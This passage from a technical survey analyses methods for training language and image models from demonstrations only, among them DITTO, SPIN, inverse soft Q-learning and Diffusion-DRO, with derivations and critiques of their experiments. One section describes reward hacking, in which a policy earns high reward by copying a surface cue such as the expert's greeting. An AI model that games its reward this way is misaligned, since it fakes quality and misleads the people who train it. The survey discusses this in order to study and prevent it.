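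With so few demonstrations, a model could easily learn to give those texts a high probability and everything else a low one. DITTO therefore keeps samples from earlier checkpoints and assumes that the model improves with each round, so it can rank the demonstrations first, followed by the samples from newest to oldest. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a current sample, 20% compare a demonstration with an older sample, and 10% compare a newer sample with an older one. The last group can teach the model which of its own answers are closer to the target. DITTO also keeps the same reference model throughout training, unlike SPIN.

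Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by particular authors, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Its average win rate was 11 percentage points higher than SFT's and 20.2 points higher than SPIN's, though SPIN was designed for thousands of demonstrations. It also did 18 points better than GPT-4 prompted with the demonstrations. In a study with 16 people, who supplied demonstrations by editing emails that GPT-4 had drafted, DITTO outperformed SFT by 12 points. Shaikh and colleagues also found that demonstrations were about ten times as sample-efficient as paired comparisons for an individual user.

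The DITTO paper also gives a condition under which the method is certain to outperform the person who wrote the demonstrations. But it justifies the artificial labels by assuming that this person's policy earns the highest possible expected reward, which no other policy can exceed. If the person is not optimal, the model has room to do better, but some of its samples may then be better than the demonstrations, which would make their labels wrong.

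### Telling quality from authorship

As with the stars in Christiano's game, the reward model may learn only to tell who wrote an answer, not how good it is. If the expert always begins with "Dear Professor" and the model being trained begins with "Hi", that model can get a high reward during reinforcement learning by changing only its greeting.

Sun and van der Schaar expect this kind of reward hacking whenever the demonstrations come from people or from a different model. They think it is even more likely when the negatives come from the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning has already removed many of the differences in quality, so small differences in wording or format make up more of what remains.

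Their solution is to leave the demonstrations out of the pairs. They first fine-tune the initial model, $\pi_0$, on the demonstrations to get $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, and then train the reward model to prefer answers from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ to answers from $\pi_0$. Both versions share most of their habits, so more of the difference between them comes from what fine-tuning taught. An ideal classifier trained on these pairs would give the reward

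$$r(x,y) = \log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x) - \log\pi_0(y \mid x).$$

Optimising this reward moves the model further in the direction SFT already moved it. That helps if SFT moved it towards better answers. But if SFT also made the answers longer, the reward will favour longer answers too.

Sun and van der Schaar tested the idea on prompts from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, with GPT-4 writing the demonstrations. They used best-of-N sampling, in which the fine-tuned model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Their choice of pairs worked better than either way of using the demonstrations as positives. They also compared their reward model with one trained on human preferences, using GPT-4 as the judge. For harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the answers picked by their model in 42% of comparisons and those picked by the preference-based model in 23%, with ties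 in the rest. For helpfulness, the figures were 32% and 38%. Because GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, it was judging answers from models trained to imitate it, which may have favoured the demonstration-based reward.

Zeng and colleagues' policies improved even though they paired demonstrations with samples from a fine-tuned model, which Sun and van der Schaar warn against. Part of the reason may be that Zeng and colleagues retrain the reward model on new samples as the policy changes, while Sun and van der Schaar train theirs only once. Once the policy has learned to write "Dear Professor", the greeting no longer distinguishes demonstrations from samples, so the reward model has to rely on other differences.

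### Covering the expert's answers or choosing among them

The KL divergence that SFT minimizes is large if the policy rarely gives an answer that the expert often gives. Sun and van der Schaar call this mass-covering, because the policy has to spread its probability over everything the expert does. The reverse divergence, from the policy to the expert, is large if the policy often gives answers that the expert rarely gives. It is mode-seeking, meaning the policy can concentrate on one kind of good answer and ignore the others.

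If a policy can match the expert exactly, doing so minimizes both, so the choice between them matters only when it can't. Suppose the expert writes a formal letter or a friendly one, each with probability 0.4995, and an awkward mixture of the two with probability 0.001. Suppose also that a small model can only give all three letters equal probability, or give the formal one 0.98 and the others 0.01 each.

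| Divergence | Equal probabilities | Mostly formal |
|---|---|---|
| Expert to policy (as in SFT) | 0.40 | 1.61 |
| Policy to expert | 1.67 | 0.64 |

The first option scores better under SFT, although a third of its letters would be awkward. The second scores better under the reverse divergence, but it loses the friendly letter. A developer who wants one reliably good answer may accept that loss, but one who wants varied stories probably won't.

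The reverse divergence is harder to minimize because it depends on the probability that the expert would write the model's answers, which the demonstrations don't provide. A discriminator can estimate the ratio between the expert's and the model's distributions, but it needs retraining as the policy changes, which can be unstable and take a lot of compute.

Sun and van der Schaar use the same distinction to explain their SFT results. In the harmlessness task, where most good answers are some form of refusal, SFT alone scored higher than the demonstrations on a separate reward model. In the helpfulness task, where good answers vary much more, it scored lower.

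### A penalty that needs no samples

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid generating negatives at all. They treat each token as an action $a$, the text so far as a state $s$, and the text with the new token as the next state $s'$. IRL normally needs samples to estimate how much reward the current policy collects. For an optimal policy, however, this total (with an entropy bonus for varied choices) equals the value of the first state. That value can be written as a sum over any path, including the expert's:

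$$v(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(v(s_t) - \gamma\, v(s_{t+1})\big).$$

Everything in the sum cancels except the first value, as long as the values stay bounded and $\gamma$ is less than one. With this substitution, the method known as inverse soft Q-learning becomes the SFT loss plus a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\Big[-\log\pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, v(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

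The expression inside the square has the same form as the reward in Cao and colleagues' identifiability result. The value $v(s)$ is computed from the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, so the penalty pushes the logit of each demonstrated token toward the discounted value of the text that follows it. This makes each token's score depend on later ones, which ordinary SFT doesn't require. Setting $\lambda$ to zero recovers ordinary SFT.

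However, adding the same number to every logit at one step changes $v$ but not the probabilities. With one demonstration per prompt, a flexible enough model could therefore reduce the penalty to zero without changing its policy. Any benefit from the penalty must come from how prompts and steps share parameters and from the path training takes.

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the method with SFT on tasks such as summarization and mathematics, using models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters. Models trained with the method did as well as those trained with SFT or slightly better, and their answers were more varied, so the method helps with SFT's tendency to narrow a model's range. It requires little extra computation and never treats a good answer by the model as a bad example.

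### When the model is as good as the expert

The artificial labels become less reliable as the model improves. For the two-letter example, the table shows how often the demonstration really is the better letter, assuming that polite is always better and that the expert is polite 90% of the time.

| Model's share of polite letters | Demonstration better | Equally good | Sample better |
|---|---|---|---|
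| 20% | 72.0% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 82.0% | 9.0% |
| 97% | 2.7% | 87.6% | 9.7% |

When the model equals the expert, wrong labels are as common as right ones. Once it is better than the expert, wrong labels are more common, and training moves it back toward the expert. With $\lambda = 1$, an exact round of SPIN would lower the share of polite letters from 97% to 90%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits how well the model can perform.

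Even when the model matches the expert, the errors cancel only on average over everything the expert might write, and the dataset has just one demonstration per prompt. Suppose two letters, A and B, are equally good, the expert would write each half the time, and the dataset happens to contain A. A model that also writes each half the time is already perfect. It learns nothing when it samples A, because the two letters in the pair are identical, but whenever it samples B, B is labelled worse than A. Training therefore pushes the model towards always writing A.

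Similar prompts for which the expert happened to write B would push the other way, so a model that treats all these prompts alike would stay balanced. But a large model can memorize which letter goes with which prompt. The proof that SPIN stops at the expert's distribution therefore does not rule out this kind of overfitting. SFT can also overfit this way.

How much this matters depends on the task. DITTO tries to reproduce one person's style, so a sample that sounds less like that person is worse. In mathematics, a model's solution may be as correct as the expert's, or shorter. The developer could check the answers and drop pairs in which the sample is correct, but that check adds information the demonstrations don't contain.

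### Where the improvement comes from

A model's own samples cannot contain new information about what people want, because they depend only on the model, the prompts and chance. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues make this argument about reward models and reinforcement learning in general in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). They prove that if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, and training finds the exact optimum, then learning a reward first leads to the same policy as training on the data directly.

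They also prove a result about SPIN. Suppose that SPIN used a linear loss, $-d$, instead of the logistic one, and always took its samples from the current policy. The average contribution of the negatives to the gradient would then be proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big] = \sum_{y'}\nabla\pi_\theta(y' \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so the negatives would have no effect on average, and the method would be SFT with extra noise. SPIN uses the logistic loss, but $d$ is zero for every pair at the start of each round, so all pairs have the same weight and the first step also points, on average, in the direction of SFT. The methods differ only later in the round, when SPIN gives less weight to pairs it already separates well and its samples come from an older policy. If SPIN does better than further SFT, as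 Chen and colleagues found, the improvement must come from how it learns, because both methods use the same data.

Swamy and colleagues looked for such a reason in experiments on summarizing Reddit posts. The experiments used paired comparisons, so they bear on demonstrations only by analogy. The team first trained Pythia models with ordinary DPO. They then trained a reward model from the same starting checkpoint on the same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and applied DPO to the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The second method's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less data.

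They then tested several explanations. One was that extra samples make the optimization easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts with such samples barely helped. Another was that reward models benefit more from varied training data, but the reward model still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from a single model. Reward models did predict held-out preferences better than policies used as rewards, which raised the question of why reward models learned more from the same data.

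Their answer is that judging can be simpler to learn than producing. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If training tends to find simple reward models first, reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, so it needs less data than direct training, which has to search all policies. Supporting this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

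If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, the gain shrank to about 1 percentage point, although such short summaries may leave less room for any method to improve. The other test scored summaries by their overlap with a human-written reference, so a judge would need to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The reward model gave no improvement in this test. Another pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

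This may also explain why Zeng and colleagues got better results with a separate reward model than with SPIN. SPIN scores an answer by summing over the policy's token probabilities, so it has to learn to produce good answers in order to score them, while a separate reward model can score an answer as a whole. But artificial pairs have a problem that ranked pairs from a single model don't. The greeting may be the simplest way to tell an expert's letters from the model's, and a learner that favours simple rules is likely to find that rule first.

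## A max-margin method for image generators

Diffusion-DRO (diffusion denoising ranking optimization) applies max-margin inverse reinforcement learning to image generators. Wu and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to teach a diffusion model what people like from good pictures alone, using only 500 of them. The method starts from the margin that Abbeel and Ng used to learn driving styles, and its basic loss adds one term to the SFT loss.

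### From two networks to one

Let $c$ be a prompt, $x_0$ a finished image and $r(c, x_0)$ its reward. The method requires a reward under which the demonstrations score at least as high, on average, as the policy's own images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\big[r(c,x_0)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim \text{policy}}\big[r(c,x_0)\big].$$

Earlier max-margin methods alternate between updating a reward and updating a policy. Doing this with two networks is often unstable, because one is trained to widen the gap in reward between the good examples and the generated images while the other is trained to close it. Adversarial imitation, which *FAIL* (2026) applies to image generation, also trains both networks.

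Wu and colleagues remove one of them with the device that DPO and SPIN also use, which is to write the reward as a log-ratio to the reference model. A diffusion model can't easily compute the probability of a finished image, so they assign the reward to the whole denoising path $\tau = (x_T, \dots, x_0)$, from pure noise to the finished image:

$$R_\theta(\tau, c) = \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(\tau \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c).$$

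The best policy under a KL penalty is the reference model reweighted by $e^{R/\beta}$. Substituting this reward gives

$$p^*(\tau \mid c) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid c)}{Z(c)}\; e^{R_\theta(\tau,c)/\beta} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid c)}{Z(c)}\cdot\frac{p_\theta(\tau \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid c)}\cdot Z(c) = p_\theta(\tau \mid c).$$

The network that defines the reward is therefore already the best policy for it. Training the reward also trains the image generator, so no reinforcement learning is necessary. A recent copy of the network, $p_{\text{old}}$, takes the place of the second player and generates the images on the policy's side of the inequality.

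### Deriving the loss

Training should make the left side of the inequality exceed the right by as much as possible. With the log-ratio as the reward, $\log Z(c)$ appears on both sides and cancels. Apart from the factor $\beta$, the margin is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid c)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid c)}\right].$$

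The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and each step follows a bell curve centered on the slightly cleaner image that the network predicts. The logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance, up to constant factors and terms, so each log-ratio becomes a difference of two squared errors.

A demonstration comes without a denoising path, so Wu and colleagues approximate one by adding noise $\epsilon$ to the picture. The correct prediction at the noisy image $x_t$ is then that noise, and the error is $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2$. On a path that the copy generated, the average step at a noisy image $x'_t$ is the one the copy predicted, so the target is $\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x'_t)$. Each noise level also has its own constant factor, which Wu and colleagues set to 1. The margin for one noise level is

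$$\Big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2\Big]-\Big[\|\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x'_t)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x'_t)\|^2-\|\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x'_t)-\epsilon_\theta(x'_t)\|^2\Big].$$

The first bracket measures how much better the network predicts the noise on a demonstration than the reference model does. The second measures how much closer it is than the reference model to the copy's own predictions. Reversing the sign and dropping the terms that don't depend on $\theta$ gives the max-margin loss:

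$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mm}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\;\underbrace{\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2}_{\text{SFT}}\;-\;\underbrace{\|\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x'_t)-\epsilon_\theta(x'_t)\|^2}_{\text{push}}\;\Big].$$

The SFT term pulls the network towards the demonstrations, and the second term pushes it away from what it recently did on its own images.

### When the push has no effect

The gradient of the push term, including its minus sign, is

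$$-\nabla_\theta\|\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x'_t)-\epsilon_\theta(x'_t)\|^2 = 2\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x'_t)-\epsilon_\theta(x'_t)\big)\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\epsilon_\theta(x'_t).$$

Just after a refresh, the network and its copy are identical, so the difference in brackets is zero and the push has no effect. Once the network moves away from its copy, the push moves it further in the same direction.

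A toy case shows how much the refresh interval matters. Suppose the network outputs a single number $a$ for every image, the demonstrations' target is 1, and the copy outputs $a_{\text{old}}$. The loss is $(1-a)^2-(a-a_{\text{old}})^2$. The $a^2$ terms cancel, so the gradient is $-2(1-a_{\text{old}})$ for every value of $a$. SFT slows down as $a$ approaches 1 and stops there. With a fixed copy that outputs less than 1, the max-margin loss keeps falling as $a$ passes 1 and has no lower bound. The table shows 30 updates from $a = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.05.

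| Updates between refreshes | Output after 30 updates |
|---|---|
| 1 (identical to SFT) | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.75, after overshooting to 1.50 |
| 30 | 3.00 |

A moderate interval between refreshes speeds up learning, while a long one makes the output overshoot. Wu and colleagues warn that frequent refreshes give the network little chance to learn what separates the expert from the policy, and that rare ones may cause it to overfit to an outdated copy.

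But Wu and colleagues set the interval to 1 in all their experiments. In their published algorithm, the copy then equals the network at every update, and the push never contributes to the gradient. Swamy and colleagues' result about SPIN predicts this, since the max-margin loss is linear in the log-ratios and the samples always come from the current policy. In SPIN the negatives cancelled on average, while here they contribute nothing even for a single image. Unless the code that Wu and colleagues ran differs from the published algorithm, the method's advantage over SFT must come from something else, most likely the threshold.

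### The thresholded ranking loss

To keep the loss from falling forever, Wu and colleagues stop training on a demonstration and a generated image once the margin between them is large enough. They restore the reference terms and set a floor $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRL}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(m,\; A+B)\big],$$

$$A=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\|^2, \qquad B=\|\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x'_t)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x'_t)\|^2-\|\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x'_t)-\epsilon_\theta(x'_t)\|^2.$$

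The sum $A+B$ is the margin with its sign reversed. The floor in the experiments is $m=-0.001$. When the sum is below this floor, the loss is constant, so its gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from the example. The reference terms did not affect the gradient of the max-margin loss, but here they help determine which examples produce a nonzero gradient. The table shows two invented cases.

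| | Still training | At the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Network's error on the demonstration | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Reference model's error on the demonstration | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| $A$ | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Copy's squared distance from the reference model on the generated image | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Network's squared distance from the copy on the generated image | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| $B$ | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| $A+B$ | 0.003 | −0.006 |
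| Loss | 0.003 | −0.001 |

The network fits the demonstration equally well in both cases, but it keeps learning in the first because it has changed more on its own images than it has improved on the demonstration.

When the copy refreshes after every update, the network's distance from the copy is zero, and $B$ is how far the network has moved from the reference model on an image of its own. As published, Diffusion-DRO is therefore SFT with a filter that skips a demonstration when the improvement on it exceeds $B$ by more than 0.001. Skipping examples that the network already fits well may plausibly reduce overfitting. But the filter does not keep the network close to the reference model, because a network that has moved far from it has a large $B$ and so skips fewer demonstrations.

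With a refresh after every update, the generated images only help decide which demonstrations to learn from. Wu and colleagues' claim that they need no negative samples is therefore more accurate than their explanation that the improvement comes from treating the policy's outputs as negatives.

### How Diffusion-DPO differs

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on labelled pairs of images. It also assigns the reward to the denoising path and reduces the log-ratios to squared errors. With $w$ for the preferred image, $l$ for the rejected one, and

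$$\Delta_w = \|\epsilon_w-\epsilon_\theta(x^w_t)\|^2-\|\epsilon_w-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^w_t)\|^2$$

for the change in error on the preferred image, and $\Delta_l$ for the same quantity on the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta'(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\beta'$ collects the constants. The target for the rejected image is the noise that was actually added to it, which the network never predicts perfectly. Diffusion-DPO therefore pushes away from rejected images from the first update, even though the network starts out identical to the reference model.

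The two losses also weight examples differently. The sigmoid gradually reduces an example's weight as the preferred image's lead, $\Delta_l-\Delta_w$, grows, while the threshold gives every example full weight up to a cut-off and none beyond it. In the table, $\beta'$ is 2,000, the strength Yuan and colleagues used to train a Diffusion-DPO model for comparison with SPIN-Diffusion. The comparison is rough because the constants differ between implementations.

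| Lead of the good image | Weight under the sigmoid | Weight under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| −0.002 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 0.02 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues object that the sigmoid forces Diffusion-DPO to use an approximation. The exact loss applies the sigmoid to a sum over all the denoising steps, whereas Diffusion-DPO minimizes an upper bound that applies it to single steps. A linear loss needs no such bound, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The max-margin loss is linear except for its threshold. Applying the threshold to single steps, as Diffusion-DRO does, therefore also gives an upper bound on the loss for the whole path. The experiments don't isolate the effect of removing the sigmoid.

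### SPIN-Diffusion

The closest rival method, SPIN-Diffusion, also needs only good images. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced it by adapting SPIN to diffusion models. In effect, it uses the Diffusion-DPO loss with an earlier checkpoint as both the reference model and the source of rejected images. To save memory, it adds fresh noise to the generated image instead of storing every step that led to it.

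Unlike Diffusion-DRO, SPIN-Diffusion keeps its opponent fixed for many updates at a time: 50 in the first round, 500 in the second and 200 in the third. This gives the network time to move away from the opponent, so the push can influence training. Refreshing the opponent between rounds still matters. Human preference scores fell when Yuan and colleagues continued the first round against the original model, and rose when they started a second round against the improved one.

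The researchers used SPIN-Diffusion to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the winning images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of prompts, image pairs and human choices. They evaluated the results with four automatic scorers. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward predict which image people will prefer for a prompt, and the Aesthetic scorer predicts how people would rate an image's looks. After one round, SPIN-Diffusion beat the researchers' own Diffusion-DPO model on 47.4% of prompts by the average of the four scores. After three rounds it won on 70.2%, although Diffusion-DPO was also trained on the losing images.

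The results behind that average differ widely between scorers. The third-round model won on 86.8% of prompts by the Aesthetic score, but on only 62.4% by PickScore, 56.2% by HPS and 55.8% by ImageReward. Yuan and colleagues also checked, on a sample of 500 prompts, how often each scorer gave the higher score to the image that people had chosen. PickScore matched people's choices 74.1% of the time, ImageReward 62.0%, HPS 61.5% and the Aesthetic scorer 51.9%, which is barely better than guessing. SPIN-Diffusion's largest gain is thus on the scorer that matched people's choices least often. PickScore's 74.1% may be too high, because its developers trained it on Pick-a-Pic data.

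### Diffusion-KTO

Diffusion-KTO learns from single images that people liked or disliked, with no need for two images of the same prompt. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, point out that such reactions are abundant on the internet, whereas ranking images takes annotators' time. Their method maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[U\big(s\,(q_\theta-q_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big], \qquad q_\theta=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)},$$

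where $s$ is 1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one. The quantity $q_\theta$ measures how much more likely the network makes a denoising step than the reference model does. The baseline $q_{\text{ref}}$ estimates how far the network has moved from the reference model in general, so a liked image has to gain more than that to count as an improvement.

The function $U$ comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Li and colleagues tested three shapes for $U$ in a small experiment with points in a plane, where liked and disliked points formed two overlapping clouds. With a concave $U$, which resembles Diffusion-DPO's loss, the model avoided the disliked points so strongly that it also missed the liked ones. With a convex $U$, it behaved much like SFT and kept producing some disliked points. The sigmoid was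 the best compromise. It gives little weight to images far above or below the baseline. That weighting may also limit the harm from wrong labels, since the concave version gives the most weight to the images that fit their labels worst.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues used Pick-a-Pic's comparisons to sort images into liked and disliked. They counted an image as liked if it had won at least one comparison, which gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. In a study with 300 responses in total, human judges preferred the resulting model to one trained with SFT on the liked images 72% of the time, and to one trained with Diffusion-DPO 69% of the time. The experiment shows that training doesn't need the images to be paired, but the judgements still came from people comparing images.

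Liked and disliked images need not share a prompt, so the two groups may also differ in subject. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model might learn to avoid cats because the disliked set has too many of them. Diffusion-DRO avoids this problem by generating its own images for the demonstrations' prompts.

### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. They took their demonstrations from the training set of Pick-a-Pic v2, which has just over a million distinct prompt-image pairs. They scored them all with HPSv2 and kept the highest-scoring 500. Training took 1,600 updates of 256 examples each, so it used each demonstration about 820 times. The tests used 500 prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2 and 3,200 from HPDv2, a benchmark of prompts for anime, concept art, paintings and photographs. Each model generated five images per prompt, and the comparison used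 the one with the median PickScore.

The table gives the share of Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts on which Diffusion-DRO's image scored higher than the competing method's. CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt. The table omits HPSv2 because it was used to choose the demonstrations.

| Rival | PickScore | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87.8% | 85.2% | 48.4% | 88.6% |
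| SFT on the same 500 images | 71.2% | 58.0% | 66.4% | 57.8% |
| SPIN-Diffusion | 56.2% | 64.8% | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 78.4% | 83.2% | 41.4% | 84.2% |
| Diffusion-DPO, starting from the SFT model | 64.0% | 55.0% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| Diffusion-KTO | 74.2% | 69.0% | 42.2% | 66.6% |
| Diffusion-KTO, starting from the SFT model | 70.2% | 58.6% | 64.0% | 58.6% |

The results on HPDv2 are similar, including a PickScore win rate of 54.9% against SPIN-Diffusion. The method's PickScore win rate exceeds 70% against the released versions of Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO, but not against SPIN-Diffusion or a Diffusion-DPO model that had also trained on the 500 demonstrations. Wu and colleagues say in their introduction that it exceeds 70% against the best existing models, but this holds only for the two released models.

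SFT on the same images is the fairest comparison, because only the training method differs. Wu and colleagues chose the SFT checkpoint with the best PickScore on the test prompts, which favours SFT. Diffusion-DRO still beat SFT on all four measures. But average scores show that most of the improvement over the original model came from SFT on well-chosen images.

| Model | PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
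|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.68 | 5.93 | 0.18 |
| SFT on the 500 images | 21.24 | 6.34 | 0.76 |
| Diffusion-DRO | 21.52 | 6.40 | 0.85 |
| Share of the total gain that SFT achieves | 67% | 87% | 87% |

The comparison with SPIN-Diffusion is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues credit their advantage to training in a single stage, but it may come from the choice of training images. Their model learned from the 500 winning images that HPSv2 ranked highest, while the released SPIN-Diffusion model they compared it with learned from winning images in general. They could not retrain SPIN-Diffusion from their own SFT model because the SPIN-Diffusion developers had not released working code for this.

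Diffusion-DRO does worst on CLIP, where it loses to the original model and to the released versions of Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO. SFT also lowers the CLIP score. Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the demonstrations moves the generator away from its text encoder, which CLIP also uses. The choice of demonstrations matters too. A second version of Diffusion-DRO used 500 images selected with PickScore instead of HPSv2. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, it beat the same three models on CLIP, with win rates of 58.6%, 51.8% and 53.6%, but it still lost to Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO on HPDv2.

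### The user study

Human judges preferred Diffusion-DRO's images to the original model's on 45 of 60 prompts (75%), to Diffusion-KTO's on 40 (66.67%) and to Diffusion-DPO's on 34 (56.67%). The Diffusion-KTO and Diffusion-DPO models had been trained from the SFT model, which made them stronger baselines than the released versions. Wu and colleagues collected 2,100 judgements for each comparison, but on only 60 prompts, with 35 people judging each one. A prompt counted as a win if most of those people preferred Diffusion-DRO's image.

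If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 26 would occur about 37% of the time, so the study doesn't establish that people prefer Diffusion-DRO to the stronger Diffusion-DPO model. The other two results are unlikely to be chance. Majority votes also don't show how strong the preferences were, since 18 votes out of 35 count the same as a unanimous vote. The study included neither SPIN-Diffusion nor plain SFT on the same demonstrations, so the evidence that Diffusion-DRO improves on either comes only from automatic scorers.

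### The demonstrations and where they came from

Wu and colleagues trained both Diffusion-DRO and SFT on demonstration sets of different sizes. Diffusion-DRO scored higher on PickScore, the Aesthetic score and ImageReward on both sets of test prompts, so its advantage doesn't depend on having exactly 500 images. CLIP scores rose with the number of demonstrations. But the images always came from the top of the HPSv2 ranking, so larger sets also contained lower-ranked images. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of having more demonstrations from that of having slightly worse ones.

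Wu and colleagues describe their method as learning from expert demonstrations only, but no expert chose the 500 demonstrations. They are the images in Pick-a-Pic, made by other image generators, that HPSv2 ranked in the top 0.05%. HPSv2 is a model of what people prefer, trained on human comparisons of images, so a great many comparisons influenced the training data before Diffusion-DRO began. The method might also work well with 500 pictures from a developer's favourite illustrator, but this experiment doesn't test that.

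Wu and colleagues acknowledge that selecting demonstrations by score also favours simple prompts, which tend to produce better images, so the model may do well only on a limited range of subjects. They claim that their loss prevents overfitting, but support this mainly with higher scores on new prompts. They do not measure how varied the generated images are or how closely they resemble the demonstrations, which would be useful to know after 820 training passes over each picture.

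### Later work and newer models

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of Diffusion-DRO on an image generator newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022. Several other papers test parts of the idea.

*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) is the closest work. It uses real images as the good examples and makes a worse version of each by having a model repaint its most noticeable parts. In one variation, the bad examples were entirely new images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the same captions, much as in Diffusion-DRO. This variation performed comparably to Diffusion-DPO on most measures. The result supports the view that generated bad examples can replace ranked ones, here with real images as the good examples instead of generated images that had won a comparison.

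Constructing the negatives carefully may help further. Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026), in *Di3PO*, observe that generated pairs often lack meaningful differences, or differ mostly in parts of the image that don't matter. They build pairs that differ only in the region they want to improve. This worked better than SFT and ordinary DPO for teaching a model to draw legible text. In Diffusion-DRO, by contrast, the generated image and the demonstration share only a prompt.

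Another approach keeps the image fixed and changes the caption. In *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) use a language model to edit a correct caption so that it no longer fits the image, for instance by changing "inside" to "outside". They then train the image generator, again Stable Diffusion 1.5, to make the image more likely under the correct caption than under the edited one. The label is fairly reliable, because a deliberately falsified caption is almost certainly worse. The method mainly teaches the model to follow the prompt, which is where Diffusion-DRO is weakest, though Cheng Xian and colleagues also report better human preference scores.

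Other work changes the role of the frozen reference model in Diffusion-DPO. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues update the reference model in a controlled way during training, which helps the model being trained explore better solutions. In *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026) remove it and maximize the margin between the probabilities of the two images in each pair. They found that a reference model hinders learning most when the target is far from what the model already does, as with a new artistic style. Demonstrations are often used to teach such targets, but their method still needs pairs.

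Poor demonstrations are a problem for SFT on larger models too. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes experiments with SDXL, a successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, in which the training images were made in only ten denoising steps and were often poor. SFT did worse than a method that used both good and bad images, probably because SFT copies the flaws of its examples, whereas a comparison can still show which of two flawed images is better.

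For newer generators, developers can also use another model to judge the images. The documentation of VeRL-Omni, a training library, includes a ready-made example that applies Diffusion-DPO to Qwen-Image. The generator produces 16 images at a time, and a vision-language model scores how well each one renders the text the prompt asks for. This method requires no demonstrations, but it only works for qualities that a model can already judge.

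## Training a judge to tell expert work from the model's

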